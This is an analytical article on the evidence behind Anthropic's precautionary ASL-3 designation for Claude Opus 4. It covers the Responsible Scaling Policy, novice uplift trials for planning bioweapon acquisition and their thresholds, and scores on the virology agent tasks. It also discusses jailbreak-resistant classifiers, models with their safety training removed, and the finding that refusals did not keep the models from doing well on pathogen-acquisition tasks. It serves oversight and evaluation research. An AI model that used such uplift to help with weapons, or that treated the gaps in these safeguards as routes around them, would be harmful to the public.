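# The biology evidence behind Claude Opus 4's precautionary ASL-3 designation

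## The rules and the evidence before Claude 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft that it had never before applied to a released model. Sonnet 4 came out under the less strict ASL-2 Standard, like every Claude model before it. Anthropic treated the two models differently because of the risk that they could help people obtain weapons, which in practice meant biological weapons. It could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with only basic scientific training to obtain them, but it judged that Sonnet 4 would not. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 would give such help, and its *System Card* (2025), the report on testing that accompanied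 the two models, called the stricter safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action".

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The rules behind both decisions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, a voluntary policy that the company first published in September 2023. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. In it Anthropic promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy pairs capability thresholds, meaning dangerous things a model might be able to do, with the safeguards a model needs once it can do them. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. The company could, however, use interim measures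 of equal strength, such as blocking a model's answers in one subject, while it finished the required protections.

To keep a model under its current safeguards, Anthropic has to show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and move to stronger safeguards, even if it has not shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that there might be a long period in which it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. A model can therefore be placed under ASL-3 either because it is dangerous or because the tests are too weak to rule that out, and an outsider cannot tell which from the label alone.

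To justify keeping a model at ASL-2, Anthropic must identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse it. It must run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score isn't caused by a badly built test. It must also try hard to get good performance out of the model, on the assumption that real attackers might get past its safeguards or steal it. Finally, it must forecast how much results will improve before the next full round of testing, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

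Until October 2024 the RSP tied this judgement to tests that Anthropic had specified in advance. Version 2.0 dropped them on the grounds that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise alarms too early. That is a fair point about a young science, but it makes the company's decisions harder to check, because no single published score determines whether a model needs ASL-3.

### What ASL-3 adds

ASL-2 already includes training models to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards must hold up against persistent attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Opus 4. Separate AI models called classifiers monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic can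 exempt vetted users who do legitimate work in the same areas. It also pays outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat the safeguards. To protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

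These security measures are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic. Version 2.2 of the RSP also removed the requirement to protect against employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Among insiders, the earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft is. The argument is reasonable for this threat. Still, Anthropic weakened the security standard just over a week before it released the first model that had to meet it, and it described the employees concerned only as a "relatively small number". The change did not affect the test for dangerous capability.

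### The novice threshold

The threshold at issue for Opus 4 is CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic STEM backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In an appendix to the RSP, Anthropic defines the comparison as how much more would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. The attackers are assumed to have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The improvement a model gives people over using the internet alone is usually called uplift.

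Most of the difficulty comes from the word "significantly", which the RSP does not quantify. Anthropic says in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it keeps a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen safeguards. The wording also differs within the document. Read literally, the summary table covers only models that help people both create or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while the appendix also covers models that help with only one of obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon.

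If Anthropic compared each model only with the one before it, or with whatever rival companies already offered, a run of modest improvements could carry its models past the threshold without any single release looking alarming. Fixing the baseline at 2023 is meant to prevent this. But a volunteer who works without the model in a 2025 experiment still searches the internet of 2025, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make.

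Within this broad definition, Anthropic concentrates on the most damaging biological agents, especially those that could cause pandemics. It does not worry much about a model revealing one isolated fact. According to Anthropic, biosecurity specialists it consulted, including people at the consultancy Deloitte and the research organisation SecureBio, thought that most of the danger lay in help with long processes that require repeated conversations with the model. These processes demand a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have one or more steps that can halt the whole process. The more important tests therefore follow a task from beginning to end, because a novice who gets one essential step wrong has no weapon, even if most of the other steps are right.

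Written tests can't fully measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some suspected that others overrate it as a barrier. The company did not know how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. If tacit knowledge is a high barrier, good written advice will help a novice much less than the test scores suggest.

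CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic itself tested only for biological ones. For chemical weapons it drew on analysis by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For nuclear and radiological weapons it has worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. To protect secret information, that agency shares only high-level measures and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish the results. The public evidence about Opus 4 and CBRN-3 is therefore almost entirely about biology.

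The higher ASL-4 threshold concerns whether a model could substantially uplift a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance by making a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists perform roughly like a world-class state team. Anthropic added this threshold to the policy on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude 4. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, the company must check that the model does not need ASL-4.

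Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the novice threshold but calls it "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and Anthropic still uses ASL-3 protections for it.

### How the tests feed the decision

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. A low enough score shows that a model is below a threshold, because a model that fails the test's easier tasks presumably cannot do the harder real-world ones. A high score is much weaker evidence, since the model may have the dangerous ability or may only be good at the test. To establish that a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic needs a rule-in test, which sets a higher bar by requiring consistent success on realistic tasks. Anthropic notes that these tests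 are much harder to run and typically involve trials with human participants. As models improve, they therefore start scoring too high to be ruled out long before anyone has good rule-in evidence, and Anthropic cannot tell whether they have crossed the threshold. For Claude 4, it focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

Refusals could spoil such tests. If a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered, and an attacker with a working jailbreak might well find out. Anthropic therefore also tests helpful-only models, which are versions with the harmlessness training removed. It lets models reason at length before answering and gives them search engines or biological software when the task requires them.

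The company also tests snapshots, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Abilities do not all improve together, so one snapshot may do better in biology while another does better in hacking. For its internal report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gathered the scores from every snapshot, which guards against clearing a model because its final version happened to score unusually low. The published system card gives results for the final model unless it says otherwise. Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive, so the people who made the decision saw more evidence than the public can.

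Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, writes a report on its findings, and the Alignment Stress Testing team reviews and criticises it. Both documents go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the RSP. These two decide which standard the model needs and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The company also asks outside experts for their views on the results, but they have no vote. The test results therefore receive serious internal criticism, but the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

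### The verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

*Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, an early account of Anthropic's work on biology, reported that the company's models showed only "the first very early signs" of danger. The results were less reassuring by February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first results for that model were hard to interpret, so the two internal teams went through several rounds of argument instead of the usual single exchange. TIME later reported that Anthropic had delayed the release by ten days because of unclear bioweapons results, an episode that Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room* retells.

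The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were mixed. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the model gave novices some uplift when they drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with average scores about twice those of people working without it. But every plan, including the best one, contained critical failures, meaning errors that would make a real attempt fail. Some specialists who questioned the model at length thought it made too many critical errors for anyone to succeed with its help from start to finish, while others pointed to notable improvements in its knowledge of certain stages.

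Meanwhile, the automated tests had begun to provide less reassurance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the human baseline on a set of virology questions. Models already did so well on a public test of laboratory knowledge that Anthropic declared it saturated, meaning it could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. A longer virology task, which required the model to work through a whole process, gave a result in the middle range, where Anthropic could not rule ASL-3 in or out.

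Anthropic decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds and released it under ASL-2. Since Anthropic accepted that the model gave some help, the decision relied heavily on the critical failures, which meant that the help did not produce a workable plan. The evidence had a small weakness, because the company ran the trials with novices on earlier snapshots and did not repeat them on the final model. Instead, it checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier scores.

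In the same document Anthropic wrote that it saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". This is a little hard to reconcile with "sufficiently far away". Both can be true only if "far" means less than one generation of models, and the next generation arrived three months later. The company acted on the forecast by speeding up work on classifiers and monitoring, and after the launch it decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not tests had shown a need for them. Anthropic again reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) that its models fell short of the thresholds for substantial risk, while matching or exceeding expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology.

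## The trial in which novices planned a bioweapon acquisition

The most direct way to test for the CBRN-3 threshold is to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare what they produce. Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on both Claude 4 models, which was unusual. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, found such a trial only at Anthropic. OpenAI had earlier run one with GPT-4 and Meta with Llama 3, as Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

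### How the trial worked

Anthropic hired outside participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply AI developers with contract workers. It put them in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, with its safeguards removed, and could use its extended thinking mode and Research tool, which runs long searches. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about which tools to use or how.

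Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps on the way to a weapon. Anthropic has not published the rubric, presumably because a list of what a good plan must contain would help anyone trying to write one. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what a given score consists of. A plan might score 60% because most of its steps are right and the rest are missing, or because every step is roughly right but none is complete, and these two plans could differ greatly in how useful they would be to an attacker.

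Anthropic also does not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random, or whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from people who had used Claude, though neither detail would help an attacker. If the stronger participants landed in one group, or if the graders expected better work from the people with Claude, the gap between the groups would partly reflect that.

The contractors also had only two days and no motive beyond their pay, while the hypothetical attackers in Anthropic's policy have up to a year. It isn't clear which way the short time biases the result. With more time, the control group might find on their own much of what Claude told the others, but people with Claude could also question it more about the weak points in their plans.

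### What the participants achieved

The control group scored 25% on average. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. To get the uplift ratio, Anthropic divided the average score of each group that had a model by the average of the control group, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. (Dividing the rounded percentages gives slightly lower figures.)

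Every participant's plan, with or without Claude's help, contained critical errors that would have kept it from working as written. Anthropic later reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group.

The rubric gives credit for each part of a plan, but a single serious error can make the whole plan fail. The average score of 63% for novices with Opus 4 therefore doesn't mean that they were nearly two thirds of the way to a weapon. Anthropic reported that one participant scored 91% in the earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where every plan had at least one critical failure.

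The failures are good evidence that Opus 4 could not help a novice produce a workable plan within two days, but weaker evidence about a persistent person who has months to find the remaining errors. In February 2025, such failures had helped persuade Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3 protections. Every plan still contained them in May, but Anthropic no longer considered that enough to rule out ASL-3.

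Opus 4's score also differs from what earlier research would suggest. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment with a similar design, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people wrote with AI models and plans they wrote with the internet alone. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. That is the most likely explanation, given how much models improved between the two experiments, although the participants and graders also differed.

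### The lines at 2.8 and 5

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the uplift ratio was 2.8 or less. A ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would mean significant additional risk. Anthropic does not define raw uplift.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below the lower threshold, so taken at face value, the trial put the model on the acceptable side. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It judged that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar, although participants used an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of that model.

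This is consistent with the margin that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires, but Anthropic has never published how wide the margin must be. Outsiders can infer only that 1.70 was low enough and 2.53 was not. The boundary that mattered for this trial lies somewhere between those values and is neither of the two thresholds that the company published.

The upper line has a stranger problem, which comes out as soon as one works through the arithmetic.

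| | Average score | Uplift ratio | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% ± 13% | 1 | 0 points |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points |
| Needed for a ratio of 2.8 | 70% | 2.8 | 45 points |
| Perfect plans from everyone | 100% | 4 | 75 points |
| Needed for a ratio of 5 | 125% | 5 | 100 points |

With a control score of 25%, the group with the model needs an average of 70% to reach the lower line. Opus 4's group fell 7 points short of that. The upper line and the alternative line both stand for significant additional risk. If scores stop at 100%, as percentages usually do, Opus 4's group could not have reached either one, even if every participant had written a perfect plan. The upper line requires an average of 125%. The alternative line requires a raw uplift of 0.8, and if raw uplift is the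 control group's score subtracted from the other group's score, it cannot exceed 0.75.

Ho and Berg suggest another formula for raw uplift, which divides the difference between the two groups' scores by the score of the group with the model. They find this less natural than simple subtraction, but it explains why Anthropic offered the two figures as alternatives. If one group scores five times as high as the other, four fifths of its score is uplift, so a ratio of 5 and a raw uplift of 0.8 are the same threshold. The threshold is still out of reach under this formula, because a perfect score against a control score of 25% again gives 0.75.

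The lower line has a related weakness. It only works as a warning if novices do badly on their own, because a higher control score leaves less room for improvement. If the control group had scored 36%, perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have produced a ratio just under 2.8, and the risk would have been acceptable by Anthropic's lower line. A model that turned mediocre plans into flawless ones would look safer than one that turned hopeless plans into poor ones.

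### What groups of eight to ten can show

The averages come from very few people, and the uplift ratio is sensitive to small changes in the control group. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the control average from 25% to 22.5% and raised Opus 4's ratio to 2.8. With a control average of 12%, the ratio would be about 5.3, above the threshold for significant additional risk, and with an average of 38% it would be about 1.7, the same as Sonnet 4's.

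These last two figures come from moving the control score down and up by 13 points, the amount after the ± sign. Anthropic does not say what the sign means, so it is unclear whether an error of that size is likely. The ± amounts might be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores spread around the average. In that case the averages are more reliable than they look, because in a group of this size an average varies only about a third as much as individual scores do. A rough calculation on this assumption puts Opus 4's true ratio between about 1.7 and 3.7, with 95% confidence. If the ± amounts are instead margins of error on the averages, the range is wider.

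On either reading the trial cannot settle whether Opus 4's true ratio is above or below 2.8. Anthropic was right not to lean on a gap of 0.27 between the result and its line. (If the figures are standard deviations, the same calculation gives Sonnet 4 a range of roughly 1.1 to 2.5, which stays below the line.)

The evidence that Opus 4 helped at all is much stronger. A 38-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, even in groups this small, unless the ± figures greatly understate the uncertainty. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a similar effect in a related trial of 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology. Those who had a model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans for acquiring a virus than those who had only the internet.

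### The change of rubric

The Claude 4 results are also difficult to compare with those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Deloitte changed the marking scheme in between.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran two trials, one with contractors from Sepal and one with its own employees. Participants had 12 hours spread over two days. The contractors averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and the employees averaged 27% and 57%. Scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model in both trials, and the model did about as well as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Anthropic called these trials "small experiments" in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*.

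When Anthropic published the Claude 4 results three months later, it gave the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 1.53, using "Deloitte's updated rubric". It did not explain what Deloitte had updated. It also did not publish the new average scores behind the ratio, so readers cannot tell whether the new rubric lowered the scores of plans written with Claude or raised the scores of those written without it.

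The revised ratio of 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fairer baseline for the Claude 4 scores than the original 2.1, because it uses the same rubric. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 is slightly higher than the revised figure, though lower than the original. Opus 4's 2.53 is modestly higher than the original figure and far higher than the revised one. Under the same rubric, participants using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50% higher than the control group, and those using Opus 4 scored about 150% higher, which makes Anthropic's concern about Opus 4 easier to understand.

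The thresholds of 2.8 and 5 stayed the same when the rubric changed. The new rubric cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by more than a quarter, so 2.8 probably became harder to reach. Nobody outside Anthropic and Deloitte knows how Opus 4 would have scored under the old rubric. If its ratio had shifted in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well above the acceptable limit of 2.8. It may not have shifted that way, since a revision can affect good and bad plans differently. But whether Opus 4 stayed under the limit may have depended as much on the rubric as on the model.

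In February Anthropic had also used a simpler threshold. Before the trials it had specified that an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, while scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The Claude 4 system card does not mention the 80% threshold. Opus 4's 63% would have fallen between the two figures, which again suggests an uncertain result. A fixed score has advantages over a ratio because participants can reach it and it doesn't depend on the control group's performance. The "raw uplift" of 0.8 in the Claude 4 card may be a remnant of this 80% threshold under a misleading name. If so, participants could reach it, but it would no longer measure uplift.

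### Objections to the lines

Critics noticed the arithmetic within weeks of the release. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, called the trial's thresholds "absurd". He also complained more broadly that Anthropic reports many results and thresholds but mostly doesn't explain what the thresholds mean or which tests its decisions depend on. The trial supports this complaint. Opus 4 would have been cleared if the 2.8 threshold had decided the matter. Something else decided it, and Anthropic's only explanation is that the result was "sufficiently close".

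Ho and Berg are milder critics, though they too could not tell where the thresholds came from. They note that a score of 125% might make sense if the rubric allowed scores above 100%, but Anthropic does not give the range of possible scores. They accept that some secrecy about the rubric is probably justified. Publishing the range, however, would not help anyone build a weapon. They also worry that AI companies have a commercial incentive to test too little or report less than they find, and that outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust.

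Critics could find fault with Anthropic's numbers partly because it had published some. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear risk thresholds for their own biological tests. They also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections, so their objection to its thresholds is not an argument that Opus 4 was safe. If anything, an upper threshold that no model can reach errs toward understating risk, because a company that relied on it would never find significant additional risk.

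Someone at Anthropic seems to have accepted the point about the ceiling. *Claude 4 You: Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, includes the remark that five times 25% is 125% and a reply, apparently from an employee, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". The reply adds that the company measures uplift in several ways. If the reply did come from Anthropic, it also answers Ho and Berg's question about the range, since a metric that caps out has a maximum.

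The earlier system card contains the best clue to where the thresholds came from. In it, Anthropic wrote that its threat analysis had suggested the figures of 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" uplift trial, meaning one that would also test practical skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. A ratio of 5 makes sense in such a trial. If one novice in a hundred would succeed without a model, a fivefold increase means five in a hundred. But Anthropic later applied the same ratios to a written test on which people without a model already score 25%, where a fivefold increase would require an impossible score of 125%.

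Anthropic defends its threshold in both system cards. It says that written trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world, but that it adopted a similar threshold anyway "to be conservative in our ASL-3 rule-out decisions". The reasoning seems to be that a model will help people less in a laboratory than on paper, because it cannot supply manual skill or scarce materials, so a model that stays under 2.8 on paper should be well under 2.8 in practice. Whether written plans do predict success in a laboratory is a question for the later trials. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post made a similar case for high thresholds in general, arguing that current tests are very poor measures of what models can do in real work.

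This argument supports a demanding upper line, but not an unreachable one. It is also weaker than it looks for the lower line, because average scores can understate how much a model improves someone's chance of getting everything right. Suppose a plan has four essential steps, and a novice gets each one right 25% of the time with the internet and 63% of the time with a model. The average scores are then 25% and 63%, as in the trial, and their ratio is about 2.5. But the chance of getting all four steps right rises about fortyfold, from 0.4% to 16%. The trial was much more complicated than this, and nobody in it produced a sound plan, but the example shows that the real-world ratio could be higher than the ratio on paper. A line of 2.8 is cautious only if practical obstacles outweigh this effect, which the trial didn't measure.

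### What Anthropic did with the trial afterwards

Anthropic has not since explained where the two figures came from. Its September 2025 account of the trial described the scores and the critical failures but omitted the threshold lines. It claimed only that the results demonstrated the "underlying plausibility" of a model giving a malicious non-expert better help than the internet does. The evidence supports that claim, which is more modest than one about thresholds.

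Anthropic also released a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, under ASL-3, but by then the tests for that level no longer included the acquisition trial. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes the thresholds for individual tests as a "useful reference point" for a decision that rests on all of the evidence. That description fits the Opus 4 decision better than anything in the Opus 4 system card does.

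Anthropic continued to run written trials, but with experts and for the higher ASL-4 threshold. In one, people with PhD-level expertise planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus. This time Anthropic set cutoffs that participants could reach. It would treat either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group with the model as an important signal. The second cutoff does not depend on the control group.

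The result again depended on the control group in the trial of Opus 4.5, which gave all participants four days instead of the two allowed in the same trial of Opus 4. The published ratios imply that the control score rose from about 27% to about 34%. Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical failures. Its ratio was much closer to the threshold than Opus 4's had been in the acquisition trial, but Anthropic counted it as below the threshold and did not apply ASL-4 safeguards. The company said it considered these thresholds highly conservative, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless.

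## The multi-step virology tasks

Besides the acquisition trial, in which people wrote plans with Claude's help, Anthropic tested what Claude could do alone. It gave the model two long virology tasks to complete as an AI agent, planning its own steps and using software tools to carry them out. On one task, Opus 4 scored above the line Anthropic had set for ruling in ASL-3, but the company still held that it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold.

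### What the model had to do

Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, an American scientific services company. Each task covers the process of acquiring one pathogen, which Anthropic does not name. The model designs the workflow in one part, including the molecular sequences it requires, and writes step-by-step laboratory protocols in the other. To succeed, it must complete every subtask accurately.

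The model could use search and specialised biology software. When it failed, Anthropic looked for the reason and rewrote the prompts, because a badly prompted model looks safer than it is. Anthropic scored the results by how close they came, in molecular terms, to a working solution. Anthropic also studied whether failures came from poor reasoning over long tasks, gaps in biological knowledge or trouble with the tools, but did not publish what it found for these two tasks.

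However, the tasks do not measure uplift. Anthropic reports no human scores for them, so readers can't tell whether a graduate student with a search engine would reach 80% or whether most virologists would score lower.

### The three zones and the scores

A score below 50% rules ASL-3 out and a score above 80% rules it in. Scores in between require further evaluation. Automated tests rarely have a rule-in threshold, since rule-in tests usually involve trials with people.

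Opus 4 scored 0.83 on task 1, above the rule-in line, and 0.72 on task 2, in the middle zone. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone, so the tasks did not rule out ASL-3 for it. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in line and relied on other evidence to keep it at ASL-2.

Anthropic shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the two tasks only in charts, but it describes Sonnet 4 as slightly better than that model and Opus 4 as substantially better. Yet in February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% under the "most conservative approach" to scoring on a single task with 13 subtasks, which Anthropic built with SecureBio and Deloitte. Both of Sonnet 4's scores are lower than that. If Sonnet 4 was the better model, either the tasks must have become harder or the scoring stricter.

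Anthropic does not mention such a change, and it left the thresholds at 50% and 80%. Similarly, the thresholds in the acquisition trial did not change when Deloitte revised the rubric. Opus 4's 0.83 is probably a bigger improvement on 69.7% than it looks.

### What five attempts measure

Anthropic reports a "max of 5" score for task 1 and a "pass@5" score for task 2. It does not define either measure where it reports the results, but a max of 5 usually means the highest score among five attempts. A pass@5 usually means the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts or, on a test with many items, the share of items that the model gets right at least once in five attempts. Anthropic applies the same three zones to both scores, although the two measures are not equivalent.

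Both scores are the best of five attempts, so a user should expect a lower score from one attempt. Suppose that attempts at task 1 vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of five will then tend to be about 12 points above the average, which would put Opus 4's average near 71% and Sonnet 4's near 43%. Opus 4 would no longer be in the top zone, and Sonnet 4 would be in the bottom zone, where the test would have ruled ASL-3 out. The 10 points are an assumption, because Anthropic published neither the averages nor the spread, but that much variation would be fairly ordinary.

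For task 2, the simplest assumption is that attempts succeed or fail independently, each with the same chance of success. A pass@5 of 0.72 means that all five attempts fail 28% of the time, which implies that each attempt succeeds about 22% of the time. Sonnet 4's 0.635 implies about 18%. Under this assumption, the two models differ by about 4 percentage points per attempt, roughly half the 8.5-point gap between their pass@5 scores.

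The assumption could easily be wrong. If the model always solves 72% of the subtasks and never solves the others, its pass@5 is also 0.72, but its success rate on a single attempt is 72% too. When subtasks differ in difficulty, a pass@5 of 0.72 is consistent with an average single-attempt success rate anywhere between 22% and 72%.

The choice between the average and the best score depends on whether a novice could tell which attempt was good. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* addresses this problem for a different test, a set of questions about unusual biological engineering. The model averages 0.48 on that test, but 0.79 if one counts the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because a hypothetical adversary would not know which answers were correct. The same objection applies to much of the virology work, where a novice might learn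 that a protocol is wrong only after weeks in a laboratory. Anthropic nevertheless kept the best-of-five measures for the virology tasks in the same system card.

Best-of-five scores have some merit. An attacker with a year to spare can make more than five attempts, and can compare the answers or ask the model to criticise them. Prompting also improves after a release, so the best of five attempts today may roughly indicate what a single attempt will achieve later.

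A generous measure such as the best of five attempts is the right choice for ruling a model out, because a model whose best attempt is poor probably lacks the ability. It is much less suitable for ruling a model in, because that requires evidence of consistent success, and the best of five attempts provides none.

### Where the points came from

Anthropic attributes the improvement on both tasks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 mainly to sequence design. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, a small update to Opus 4, gave separate scores for the two parts. The last two columns below show the product and average of those scores.

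| | Sequence design | Laboratory protocols | Reported overall | Parts multiplied | Parts averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, task 1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opus 4, task 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Opus 4.1, task 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Opus 4.1, task 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Anthropic does not give its formula, but the overall scores almost exactly match the product of the two parts' scores. Multiplying makes sense for a process in which every part has to work, since a perfect design is useless if the protocol fails. It is also much stricter than averaging, which would have put Opus 4 above the rule-in line on both tasks.

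The breakdown also shows that Opus 4 had come close to mastering sequence design, which is done on a computer, and lost more points on the laboratory protocols. Its sequence design on task 1 had almost no room left to improve. On task 2, even perfect sequence design would have left it at 0.79, just under the threshold, because of the points it lost on protocols.

A model can give a novice a finished design, so progress in design may remove that barrier entirely. Someone still has to carry out the protocols, however, and tacit knowledge matters there. Scores had risen least in the part of the test closest to laboratory work.

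### Refusals and snapshots

Anthropic expected refusals to be a problem on task 1, so it also tested helpful-only models, but the final versions of both models scored higher. Their safety training evidently did not keep them from doing well on a task about acquiring a pathogen. This is a reason not to rely on a model's own refusals as the main safeguard, at least for requests like these.

Sonnet 4 refused part of task 2, so Anthropic used a helpful-only model derived from Sonnet 4 for that part. Both Claude 4 models' task 2 scores are also the best Anthropic saw across several snapshots. Sonnet 4's 0.635 is therefore a composite, and perhaps no single version of the model would have achieved it. This approach is a sensible way to estimate the most a model could do, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

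Opus 4.1 scored 0.67 on task 2 without such a substitute. In August 2025 Anthropic described this as slightly poorer performance at sequence design. A month later it explained that the score was lower because it had not used a helpful-only model.

### What it meant to cross the line once

Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, above the rule-in line of 0.80. Taken at face value, that score should have shown that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic wrote only that it was more concerned because of the model's higher performance on both tasks. It did not say whether a model has to pass one task or both, or what should follow if it passes one.

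Anthropic later explained, in the system card for Sonnet 4.5, that even a rule-in result does not automatically mean a model has reached a threshold, because the decision rests on all the evidence. That is reasonable and fits what the company did with Opus 4, but it also means the 80% line was always weaker than the name "rule-in" suggested.

The result was too close to the 0.80 threshold to be strong evidence anyway. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4 vary slightly between documents. Its score on task 1 was 0.83 in May and 0.84 in August, and its score on task 2 was 0.72 in August and 0.75 in September. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on task 1. Anthropic attributed this partly to answers that skipped small steps for which the rubric gives credit, and did not consider the difference from the threshold meaningful. By the same reasoning, Opus 4's 0.83 was not meaningfully above the threshold.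 By then Anthropic was calling 0.80 a "benchmark of notable capability" rather than a rule-in threshold.

Opus 4's best score of 0.83 suggests that none of its attempts completed the whole task, but given Sonnet 5's missing steps, some of the lost points may reflect terse answers rather than errors. Ho and Berg complain that tests of this kind come with too little detail for outsiders to know what a score means, whereas published benchmarks usually have example questions that anyone can examine. Anthropic could have said how many of the lost points were for errors that would have stopped the process, without revealing what the errors were.

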